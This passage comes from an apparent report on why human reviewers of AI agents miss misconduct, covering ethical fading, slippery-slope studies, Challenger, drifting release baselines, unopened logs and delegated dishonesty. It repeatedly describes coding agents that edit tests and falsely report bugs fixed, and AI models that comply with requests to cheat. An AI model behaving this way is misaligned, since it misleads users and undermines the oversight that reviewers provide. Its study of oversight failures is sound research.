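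Severity codes tend to rank incidents by damage. If the hidden bug hasn't hurt anyone yet, the incident gets a low rating, such as "Severity 3", and a release committee sees that rating. The rating doesn't show that a false report that did no harm this time may still be a sign that the agent will misreport more serious things later.

Removing all descriptive language would not solve the problem. Eriksson and Strimling found in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (2014) that people who play a neutrally described game often supply their own interpretation, which can affect behavior as much as a label does. Reviewers given a bare "approve / reject" screen may therefore interpret the task differently. A programmer may see it as a code check, and a former content moderator may see it as a search for banned material.

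Narrow forms also have advantages. They are quick, make reviewers' answers easier to compare, and probably leave less room for bias, as the forensic experts' fact-counting tool seemed to. Replacing a narrow form with a broad question such as "Is this behavior ethical?" might therefore reduce fading but give reviewers' loyalties more influence. A factual question with ethical content, such as "Does the agent's report match what it did?", may avoid both problems. It is almost as easy to answer as "Do the tests pass?", and it makes honesty part of the task again. This is a proposal based on research about other people and other forms, not a finding about people who review AI.

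### "Reward hacking" or cheating?

AI developers have technical terms for conduct that most people would call lying or cheating if a person did it. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as when an agent edits a test to pass it. A "hallucination" is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

There are good reasons to use technical terms such as "reward hacking" instead of moral ones. To lie is to say something one believes to be false in order to deceive, and a reviewer usually can't tell from a log whether an agent did that. The agent may have reported success because it lost track of its own changes. "Reward hacking" also suggests looking for the cause in what the training rewarded. Moral words can also mislead by making the agent seem guilty when the people who trained or deployed it made the decisions that mattered.

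A technical term such as "reward hacking" may hide the ethical content of a review task, because the moral word it replaces may have been the only cue. As in Tenbrunsel and Messick's account of euphemism, a reviewer who reads the term for the fiftieth time may think of a known engineering problem and not of a customer who is about to rely on broken software. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the euphemism "right-sizing" replaces an accurate word with a vague one, while a technical term for an AI system's behavior may be more accurate than the moral word.

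A technical report on the coding agent's work might read, "Test file modified, suite passing, completion status inconsistent with code changes, severity 3." A plain one might read, "The agent changed the test instead of fixing the bug, then told the user that the bug was gone." The plain version makes clear that a user now believes something false, and what the reviewer would be vouching for. It would be just as true if the agent had made an honest mistake, so it doesn't accuse the agent of lying. Both sides of the argument about words focus on how to describe the machine, but describing what will happen to the people who trust the report is probably more important for the reviewer's decision.

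Plain descriptions do take longer to write and are harder to count. A team that wants to know how often its agents edit tests needs a consistent label, but it can use that label in its database and still show the reviewer the plain description.

### Moral exercises for overseers

Another approach is to train people rather than change the form. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried this with three groups during 2024. A "moral exercise" is a structured discussion of a concrete AI system, partly modeled on how early monastic communities made decisions together. Participants write down the risks they see and choose the one they think is most important, then do the same with recommendations. They read their notes aloud in a circle, without comment, while the others write down what they hear.

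The first group was 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, who spent four hours on an AI assistant their company was already testing. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated the exercise an average of 4.2 out of 5 for prompting ethical reflection and 4.8 for usefulness. The company used a report of the results in developing the assistant. The other two groups, 20 researchers at a workshop and 15 university students, did shorter versions with imagined tutoring systems and gave only informal feedback.

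One employee described something very like fading in a note. The employee wrote that the desire to prove the assistant was useful was sometimes so strong that it "prevents one from thinking about risks or alternatives". The exercise evidently gave at least one participant a chance to notice and describe this pressure.

But the pilots can't show that moral exercises improve oversight. There was no comparison group, Crafa and Scantamburlo led the sessions themselves, and they acknowledge that the effect on participants is hard to measure. The participants also discussed the risks of a planned system with time to think and a moderator to keep them on the subject, while a reviewer with 72 seconds has neither. If the three-phase model is right, it is harder to bring principles to mind at the moment of approval than in a calm discussion beforehand.

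The researchers' session also suggests that ethical language can become as routine as technical language. Crafa and Scantamburlo noticed that these participants, who knew the field best, often wrote stock phrases such as "checking for bias" and "human in the loop", and seemed less involved in the case than the company's employees, who had been discussing a tool they might soon have to use.

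## Do reviewers accept slow worsening that they would reject at once?

There is no good evidence that reviewers accept slow worsening that they would reject if it happened at once. The experiment that made the idea popular modeled an overseer quite closely, but one of its two authors no longer stands by it, and a much larger study of a similar task found no general effect. Slow worsening can still get past a reviewer who compares each version of a system only with the one before, because every step looks small. The evidence about people who oversee AI consists of usage figures and company decisions, none of which compare slow and sudden worsening, so treating it as a sign of drift is an inference.

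### Signing for a jar of pennies

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, gave people a job much like an auditor's. In the first of four experiments, 76 participants, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of how much money the jar held, which the participant could accept or reject. To accept it, they clicked a button to sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the true amount.

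One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in round 11. The other group saw estimates rise by roughly 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the same round. Both groups saw the same estimates from then through round 16, the last round.

Approvers had a conflict of interest because they earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for a rejection. The computer had a 10% chance of checking each estimate, and approvers lost $5 if it caught them accepting one that was off by more than 10%. Accepting a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, so even an approver who was certain it was off by more than 10% would come out 6 cents ahead on average, after an expected penalty of 50 cents.

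Knowingly signing a false estimate of E dollars earns an approver 0.04E − 0.50 dollars on average, which is a loss when E is below $12.50. In the gradual group, the estimates passed the 10% limit in round 4, at $11.21, and passed $12.50 in round 8. An approver who knew the true amount in the jar and cared only about money would have rejected rounds 4 to 7 and signed every estimate from round 8 on. The same approver would have signed the $14 estimates in either group, so greed alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

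Gino and Bazerman reported that over the last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the sudden group 24%. In round 11, the figures were 26% and 3%. By round 16, the sudden group was approving 37%, so many of the people who had rejected the sudden jump later approved the same inflated amount.

The jump in the gradual group's approval, from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, is hard to explain because nothing special happened to that group in round 11. The second experiment shows a similar jump, from 27% to 59%. The paper suggests that people may grow less sensitive to repeated violations, but this group had been seeing false estimates since round 4. Perhaps the jar looked emptier in the round 11 photograph.

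### Did the approvers believe what they signed?

The later experiments tested whether approvers knew that they were letting false estimates through. In the second, 74 people approved estimates for 12 rounds and then made their own. The gradual group's guesses averaged $11.14 and the sudden group's $10.23, which suggests that the gradual group had come to believe part of the exaggeration. The guesses are only a rough measure of belief, because participants earned 8% of their guess if it was within 10% of the truth, which rewarded guessing a little high. But both groups had that incentive.

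The third experiment had 148 participants, about half of them on a flat fee. People on the flat fee approved fewer inflated estimates, but the gap between the gradual group (31%) and the sudden group (16%) remained. Afterwards, participants completed word fragments such as "FR_ _ _", which could become "fraud" or "fruit". The sudden group wrote an average of 1.34 words about wrongdoing, compared with 0.96 in the gradual group. If this result were reliable, it would be valuable evidence of ethical fading, because the task gives some indication of what people were thinking about without asking them about ethics.

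In the last experiment, 65 approvers earned a dollar for each correct verdict, so leniency cost them money. The gradual group still approved 19% of the inflated estimates, compared with 3% in the sudden group. But the sudden group had seen ten correctly labeled jars and had learned what $10 in pennies looks like, while the gradual group had been learning from wrong labels. Even if the data are sound, the experiments can't show whether the approvers' moral standards slipped or only their sense of quantity.

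### What became of the finding

The paper was not among the four that Harvard investigated in the fraud case against Gino. But in the paper's entry on Many Co-Authors, Bazerman says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he has never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that the replication did not confirm the original results. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stands by them. He doesn't give the replication's sample size or estimates, so readers can't tell how small an effect it could have detected.

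Bodenschatz and Walkowitz published a separate test in 2024, using a similar audit task. Their first study had 681 participants, about nine times as many as the first jar experiment had, and found no general slippery-slope effect. The effect might still occur in some circumstances, but a company has no reason to assume that its reviewers are especially blind to gradual change.

Reviewers may be bad at spotting misconduct even when a study finds no slippery-slope effect. Both groups in the jar experiment saw the same false estimates at the end, and the experiment tested whether one group approved more of them. A study like this will find no effect if reviewers accept gradual and sudden misconduct equally often, however much they accept.

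The idea may persist partly because it matches what people already believe about wrongdoers. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023) found in *On the Highway to Hell* that observers expect someone who commits one immoral act to commit more serious ones later. A reviewer who extended this expectation to AI might become more watchful after an agent's first slightly misleading report.

### When a person's own dishonesty grows

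Psychologists also use "slippery slope" for a person's own conduct. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (2025) defines it as the tendency of people who have behaved unethically to repeat and escalate the behavior. The failed replication doesn't refute this claim, because the approvers in it were judging someone else's estimates. This tendency matters for oversight because a reviewer can, for example, skip one log and later skip most of them.

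Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, found support for such an escalation in four studies. They explained it by moral disengagement, or talking oneself out of the guilt that a bad act would normally cause. In one study, 92 people spent 50 rounds reporting which side of a screen had more dots, and could earn more by giving a false answer. The opportunities to cheat increased gradually for some people and arrived all at once in the last five rounds for the others.

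Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalyzed those data to see who ended up cheating at every opportunity. In the gradual group, 26.1% did, compared with 6.5% of the others. But the gradual group also had more practice at cheating and more time to discover that nobody objected, so the small steps themselves may not explain the difference. The evidence about moral disengagement is weaker still. Just before the final rounds, Welsh and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with excuses for wrong answers, such as how quickly the dots disappeared. Everyone classed as a constant cheater in the reanalysis had already started by then, so the excuses may have come after the cheating.

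Reeck and Ariely also report three new experiments, with 36, 78 and 79 participants. People saw a pattern of dots and earned 5 cents for naming one side and half a cent for naming the other, whether or not they were right. Participants counted as constant cheaters if they gave the better-paying answer every time in at least the last tenth of the trials where the correct answer paid less. In the first experiment 53% became constant cheaters, and in the second 19%.

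These results are not good evidence of gradual worsening. Every lie in the task was the same size, so people could only lie more often, not more seriously. Some cheated constantly from the first few trials, so they did not get worse gradually. In the third experiment, these constant cheaters rated their own conduct as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs, so they seem to have known they were being dishonest. The paper's other evidence is a reanalysis of two more data sets, both from studies that Ariely had co-authored. Given the problems with his earlier data, independent researchers should repeat this work before anyone relies on it.

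The third experiment, if it holds up, suggests a simple remedy. Among participants who saw a running total of their earnings, 45.0% became constant cheaters, compared with 10.3% of those who saw a count of how often they had chosen each side. The equivalent for an AI reviewer might be a screen that shows how many of the last hundred actions they approved and how many of the logs they opened. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, Welsh and colleagues also prevented cheating in one experiment by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat. This resembles the reminders that failed to replicate elsewhere, so it also needs to be replicated.

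By contrast, *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis et al., 2017) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe bribery when they could do it in a single step than when they could work up to it. Participants played a bidding game in which they could bribe an official. As PsyPost describes it, some players could invite the official on a private vacation, which secured an advantage in all the later rounds. Others could start with a banquet, which secured an advantage in a quarter of the rounds, and offer the vacation later. Both routes cost the same in total. One possible reason for the result is that people have to justify a single offense only once.

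### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The best-known account of slow worsening in an organization is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed these joints, and the designers meant the rings never to touch hot gas. But engineers had found a partly eroded ring as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and more damage on later flights.

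Each time, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, studied the damage and found a reason to keep flying. Tests suggested a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and there was a second ring behind the first. Damage that would once have been alarming came to be expected and counted as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the rules and believed the risk was acceptable.

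The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that the design did not allow for any erosion, so erosion meant that something was wrong. A ring that had burned only a third of the way through therefore did not have a safety margin of three. He also objected that officials had treated each successful flight with damaged seals as evidence that the next one would be safe. They should have compared the damage with what the design allowed, not with the damage on earlier flights.

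Some critics think Vaughan's account understates pressure from above. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that it attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing six months before the accident that a failed joint could kill the crew. The night before the launch, the company's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected. These engineers had not come to see the danger as normal, so at least part of the story is that people who recognized a risk were overruled.

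Hindsight is another problem, because organizations constantly accept small anomalies, usually without disaster, and those cases rarely get written about. Investigators of the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found a similar history of tolerated damage, in that case from foam that struck the shuttle during launch. Their finding makes the pattern more credible, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Vaughan helped write their report. Neither case depends on the jar experiment, so its failure doesn't weaken them.

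### Signs of drift among people who oversee AI

People give coding agents more freedom as they gain experience using them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its agent Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%.

The innocent explanation is that users' trust is justified. Users learn which jobs the agent does well, and they may stop approving each step because they find it more useful to monitor the work as a whole and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's figures give this some support, since experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. People who find the agent reliable are also more likely to keep using it, so part of the increase in automatic approval may come from less trusting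 users leaving rather than from users changing their minds.

The worrying explanation is that users stop checking because nothing bad has happened yet, much as NASA took comfort from earlier flights. An agent that causes serious damage once in 2,000 sessions will give most people several hundred sessions without trouble. Overall approval rates can't separate the two explanations. It would help to know whether users give the agent more freedom only on tasks where it has a good record, and whether they go back to checking after a failure or when a new model replaces the old one. (Some users who still get approval requests may click through them without reading, but that is a lapse of attention, not a change in standards.)

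Companies have also changed their safety thresholds as their models approached them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped asking whether a model could replace a junior researcher and started asking how fast AI was progressing. METR's criticism of the old question was a good reason for the change, and the new threshold was not obviously more lenient, since Anthropic's models were soon close to it or past it.

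An earlier change looks worse because of its timing. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic announced that it was applying stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard that those protections had to meet. The standard no longer required the company to be able to stop theft of the model by employees who already had access to the systems that process it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized Anthropic for lowering the bar at the last minute. Anthropic may have learned while preparing the protections that stopping such insiders was a separate and much harder problem. But a company that can't meet a standard in time also has a motive to conclude that the standard was badly drawn. We can't tell from the timing which happened, but it is a good reason to ask for the company's reasons in writing before the model is ready.

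Companies can also move a threshold in response to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This may be reasonable, because one company's caution does little good once the danger exists anyway. But if several companies have such a clause, each can cite the others, and the standard could fall without anyone having decided that a lower one is safe.

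Developers also often judge a new model against the one before it. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it reported that the model was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5, which it had considered its best-aligned model so far. This comparison is useful because people have used the older model for months and know its faults fairly well, and it is fair because both models take the same tests. But it becomes dangerous when a developer relies on it alone for release after release.

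### Comparing with the last version or the first

Suppose a company tests each version of a coding agent on 1,000 tasks and counts how often the agent falsely reports that it has finished. A release committee accepts any new version that makes at most 5 more false reports than the version it is compared with. Each version makes 4 more than the last.

| Version | False reports per 1,000 tasks | Increase over the last version | Verdict against the last version | Increase over version 1 | Verdict against version 1 |
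| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | Accept | 4 | Accept |
| 3 | 18 | 4 | Accept | 8 | Reject |
| 4 | 22 | 4 | Accept | 12 | Reject |
| 5 | 26 | 4 | Accept | 16 | Reject |
| 6 | 30 | 4 | Accept | 20 | Reject |

A committee that compares each version with the one before it accepts them all, and ends up with an agent that makes three times as many false reports as version 1. If customers give the agent 10,000 tasks a day, it misleads them 300 times instead of 100. A committee that compares each version with version 1 stops at version 3.

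This can happen even if the committee is neither biased nor numb. With 1,000 tasks per version, two versions with the same underlying rate of false reports would typically differ by about 5 to 7 false reports by chance. An increase of 4 is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evaluators could truthfully report "no significant difference from the previous version" five times in a row. The difference between versions 1 and 6 is about three times what chance would typically produce, and a direct comparison would almost certainly reveal it. Better ethics training would not help if the committee never made that comparison.

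Fixed baselines also have problems. Version 6 may be doing harder work than version 1 did, so more false reports don't necessarily mean the agent is less honest. The old tests may have become too easy, or version 1 may have been a poor standard. A company sometimes has good reason to choose a new baseline, but the baseline isn't fixed if the company replaces it whenever a model fails.

Comparing a new version with the last one is still right for some decisions. If version 5 is already in use and version 6 is no worse, refusing version 6 only leaves version 5 running. But to decide whether either should be running, the committee needs a fixed limit. That limit must also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. A rate of 10 false reports per 1,000 tasks may be tolerable while an agent edits test files, but not once it handles customers' payments.

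## Do reviewers look away, and do they feel less responsible when a machine acted?

A limit on false reports only helps if somebody looks for them. In experiments, about 40% of people pass up free or cheap information about how a choice affects someone else, and people are less generous when they can avoid that information. Much of this may be inattention rather than a choice not to know. People also request more dishonesty from a machine when they can give it a vague goal instead of spelling out the lie, and they feel less responsible for a bad outcome when software leaves them only one option. Only one of the experiments below had participants oversee an AI system, a drone. It measured how responsible they felt, not whether they checked the evidence, so any claim about how often AI reviewers look away is an inference.

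### The button that many people don't press

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger by choosing one of two options.

| Option | Payoffs when interests conflict | Payoffs when interests agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger |
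| B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger |

Some participants knew that option A would earn them an extra dollar and cost the stranger four. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of them chose B, the fair option.

Other participants knew only that the two sets of payoffs were equally likely. Option A would pay them $6 in either case, but they didn't know what it would pay the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't, and 86% of those took option A. Of those who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% took it. At those rates, about 48% of people who face a conflict would choose fairly when they can stay uninformed, compared with 74% when they can't.

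Anyone who cared only about how the money was divided would have clicked to look. A generous person who looks can choose B when interests conflict and A when they agree, while one who doesn't look will pick the wrong option half the time. Dana and his co-authors concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, even to themselves. Spiekermann mentions the kinder explanation that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help.

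People who review an AI agent's work might reason similarly and feel answerable for what is in the agent's summary but not for what is in the log. Spiekermann argues that people have "obligations of inquiry", or duties to find out morally important facts when they can easily do so. Reviewers can't say, as the participants in the experiment could, that nobody had asked them to investigate, because investigating is their job.

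### How common it is, and how deliberate

This finding has been replicated much more successfully than most of the others in this report so far. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the experiment, confirmed it with a double-blind design. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in *Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). They found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Participants who could avoid this information made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often than those who were given it.

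All of those studies took place in laboratories in the United States or Western Europe, or on online platforms, according to Medical Xpress (2023). A later experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries found an average gap of 20 points (Vu and Molho, 2025, *Reluctant altruism*). But results vary widely. Across 14 articles that used the original game, the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% (Grossman and Hua, 2025, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*). Studies in Norway, and others that used donations or trust games, have found no effect.

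It is less clear how much of this ignorance is wilful. Someone who doesn't click may want an excuse to be selfish or be hurrying through the task. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2021) separated these motives in experiments with 4,626 people. The control group saw the same payoffs and had the same chance to look, but the money that would have gone to the chooser went to a second stranger. People in this group had no selfish choice to excuse, so they had no reason to protect their image by staying ignorant.

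Many of them avoided the information anyway. Exley and Kessler compared the two groups and estimated that wanting to protect one's image explains at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the usual game. The rest could come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a reluctance to choose between people's interests. If those shares applied to the 40% in the meta-analysis, at most about 8 to 14 people in every 100 would be staying ignorant to protect their image.

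Vu and Molho reply that inattention can't be the whole explanation, because people who choose to look are more generous than people who receive the information automatically. But generous people may also be more attentive, which weakens this evidence. Studies that Grossman and Hua cite provide better evidence. Participants readily looked once ignorance no longer gave them an excuse for a selfish choice, whereas people who had simply overlooked the button would have had no reason to change.

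Wilfully ignorant reviewers know or suspect that there is something to find out and choose not to look. This distinguishes them from reviewers affected by ethical fading, and from the E-Settle advisers, who read the evidence and still seemed to believe their slanted valuations.

### Logs that stay closed

Many review tools show an agent's summary first and put the full log behind a link, so by default reviewers don't see everything the agent did. When the coding agent edits a failing test, the reviewer may suspect that the edit was improper. If the log confirmed this, the reviewer would have to reject the work, explain why and perhaps delay the team. They can avoid this by leaving the log closed, approving the work and truthfully saying that they saw nothing wrong.

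There seem to be no published figures on how often people who review AI agents open the underlying logs. A company could easily collect them, because its review tool can record which files a reviewer opened and for how long. But the company couldn't tell from an unopened log why the reviewer didn't open it. To find out, it could adapt Exley and Kessler's design and give the same cases to reviewers who would have to deal with the consequences of a rejection and to others who would not. If the reviewers who bear the consequences open fewer logs, the difference roughly measures how much they are looking away on purpose.

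Reading a few payoffs in the laboratory game takes seconds, but reading an agent's log may take several minutes. A reviewer whose quota leaves no time to read the log isn't wilfully ignorant. Grossman and Hua report that time pressure also makes people in the game more likely to stay ignorant, so a tight quota could both prevent honest reviewers from looking and make it easier for others to choose not to.

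Safety evaluators can avoid learning about a problem by not running a test. Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which people chose not to see unfair acts, because they would then have been responsible for punishing the offender. When the researchers made them watch, the people who usually avoided such scenes tended to punish. This experiment resembles oversight more than the money game does, because participants were judging someone else's conduct and would have had to act on what they saw.

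A strict rule about bad results can discourage people from looking for them. If failing a test would delay a model's release, an evaluator who suspects the model will fail has a reason not to run the test. If nobody runs it, the evaluator can truthfully report that there is no evidence of the problem. Evaluators also have innocent reasons to skip tests, which take time and computing power. But if the experiment carries over, an evaluator who would rather not run a test may still act properly on the result when a fixed schedule requires the test. The company could agree on the list of tests before anyone can guess the results, and reports could list "not tested" separately from "tested and not found".

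A release committee can stay ignorant without refusing any information, because it receives a summary of the transcripts and nobody expects its members to ask for the originals.

Changing the default may help more than appealing to conscience. In a 2014 study by Grossman, the share of people who stayed ignorant fell sharply when they had to choose whether to look, and was lowest when the information appeared unless they asked to hide it. This suggests showing people who review an AI agent's work the log, opened at the point where the agent changed the test, instead of a link to it. Reviewers can still ignore the log, especially if it is long.

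Smaller changes in design have had inconsistent effects. In a recent experiment, Grossman and colleagues reduced ignorance by putting the decision to look on a separate screen from the decision about money, but Grossman's earlier work had found almost no difference between the two layouts. Describing the selfish choice as corruption and prompting people to feel empathy both had no effect. In the 20-country experiment, publishing people's decisions online barely changed what they gave. Vu suggests that a strongly moral message may make people more likely to look away because it threatens their self-image, though researchers have yet to test this systematically. If so, putting a warning about integrity above the link to the log could lead fewer reviewers to click it.

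### Harm at one remove

People also judge others more leniently for causing harm through an intermediary. In experiments that Neeru Paharia, Karim Kassam, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman published in 2009, some participants read about a drug company that raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read that the company sold the drug to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. Participants who read only one version judged the company more harshly for raising the price itself, although patients paid less in that case. Those who read both versions side by side thought selling the drug was worse.

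The reversal suggests that an intermediary distracts people from the harm, and that a comparison can draw their attention back to it. A reviewer who sees only "agent completed task" may think less about the misled customer than one who also sees what a person would have had to write to mislead the customer the same way.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the intermediary is a machine. Participants watched ten private die rolls and earned a cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 6 every time paid best. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report them.

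| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who chose honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | Reported each number | About 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A machine that pursued a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

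The first study had 597 participants, who had no choice about whether to delegate. The second had 801, who could report the rolls themselves, and about half of those who were offered a machine used it. Honesty rates among people who delegated were nearly the same in both studies.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of explicitly ordering a lie. A participant who writes a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6" can't easily deny what it means, while one who turns a dial toward profit can leave the method to the machine. But some people may have chosen a middle setting on the seven-setting dial without thinking of it as a request to lie. Relabeling the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" gave similar results, so the wording of the labels doesn't explain the effect.

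A third study suggests that vagueness matters more than whether the agent is a machine. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. The participants classified about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating, and the study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

When an instruction called for full cheating, many human agents reported honestly instead, even though this cost them money, but three of the four AI models complied 98% of the time and the other 79%. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced compliance the most.

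### Do these results apply to reviewers?

Köbis and colleagues studied people who give instructions and profit from the result. A reviewer usually does neither, so the honesty rates in the table don't predict how many false reports a reviewer will let through.

They apply best to someone who both assigns the work and reviews it. An engineer might tell a coding agent to "get all the tests passing by five o'clock" and then review the result. The engineer never mentions editing tests, but the instruction gives the agent a reason to do so, much as the dial did. When the edited test arrives, the engineer benefits from the shortcut and can say that they never asked for it. Many people who use coding agents both assign and approve the work.

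Some evidence suggests that people in this position leave a convenient result alone. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues in which people failed to correct a machine's decision when it benefited them. It also cites Dong and Bocian (2024), who found that people assign more responsibility to an AI when they share a transgression with it than when another person does. An overseer may therefore see a colleague's responsibility for an agent's false report more clearly than their own.

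The case is much weaker for a reviewer who gave no instruction and gains nothing. Approving a misleading summary does resemble turning the dial, because both are vague acts that don't require the person to state the lie. If that vagueness makes dishonesty feel less wrong, reviewers should take more care when a form makes them write "the agent fixed the bug" than when they click a button marked "approve". Nobody appears to have tested this on reviewers.

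The behavior of the human agents may be more relevant. In an ordinary workplace, a manager who wants something dishonest done usually needs an employee to do it, and the employee may refuse. If an AI agent does it instead, the reviewer may be the only other person who can object.

### Handing over a moral choice

Hüholt and Szech studied people who could hand over a difficult decision from which they gained nothing. In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, people chose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A for seven children. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Participants could also delegate the choice, some to another participant and others to an AI they knew almost nothing about. If they delegated, they would never learn which charity received the money.

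In the first experiment, with 800 participants, most of them students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, which used larger samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. The higher rates for the AI are surprising because people in surveys usually say they don't want machines to make moral decisions. Asking people which donation to destroy, instead of which to make, had no significant effect on how often they delegated.

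The second experiment also tested whether people delegate to escape responsibility. If they do, they should delegate more when a real donation depends on the choice than when the donation is hypothetical. Overall, about 23% delegated in both cases. But delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7% when the donation was real, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Hüholt and Szech had not predicted that fall, and they suggest that people may feel a duty to decide for themselves if the alternative is someone just like them.

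Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its capability for this kind of decision higher when the donation was real (2.81 on a five-point scale) than when the choice was hypothetical (2.63). Those with a human delegate gave AI the same rating in both cases. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-serving belief, in which people convince themselves to trust the AI because that makes it easier to hand over the decision. The effect is small, about 0.17 standard deviations, and the average rating was still below the middle of the scale.

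Participants' explanations only partly support that reading. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% gave the second. People may have trusted the AI, or they may have used it as a more respectable reason for avoiding the choice. Only about 27 people delegated to a person, so the comparison is rough.

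People who delegated reported feeling about three quarters of a point less responsible on the five-point scale, and the drop was slightly larger for those who delegated to the AI. The experiment can't show whether delegating reduced their sense of responsibility or whether people who felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

AI review is supposed to leave the decision with a person, but a reviewer can delegate in practice by always accepting the agent's recommendation. In the second experiment, 41% of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. If reviewers behave similarly, they will lean on the agent most in the hard cases, where a company most needs their judgment. (They may also do this because they overestimate the machine, with no wish to avoid responsibility, which is ordinary automation bias.)

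### Feeling responsible for a crash

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to real oversight. In the study, 274 people monitored a delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI assistant blocked actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one available.

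In every video except the last, the assistant left the correct action available. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure. They then rated their own responsibility and that of the AI and its developer.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the outcome and understood less about it. People with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. The number of options did not affect how responsible participants held the developer. According to the paper's abstract, it did not affect how responsible they held the AI either, but the results section shows a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

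Participants with a single option made better decisions, because they could hardly choose a wrong one, but they felt less responsible. Faas and colleagues see this as a dilemma for designers. Removing some of the bad options while leaving at least two did not reduce the sense of responsibility, but it did not significantly improve decisions either.

Part of the result may simply reflect that people with several options made more mistakes in the earlier videos, so they had more crashes of their own to feel responsible for. The group with one option had mostly seen the drone succeed, until a crash they could not have prevented. The experiment was also a simulation, and the participants were not professional overseers.

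Nobody in any group could have prevented the crash in the last video. If participants were thinking of that crash when they answered, those with several options felt more responsible only because they seemed to have a choice. A company could exploit this by giving its reviewers options that make no difference. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them all could not save the drone. Someone reviewing an AI is in a similar position if their manager routinely overrules their rejections.

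A stronger sense of responsibility may not improve oversight either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes studies of people using self-driving cars. Those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the road. But how much people felt in control (their sense of agency) had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back the wheel in an emergency.

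### Blame without control

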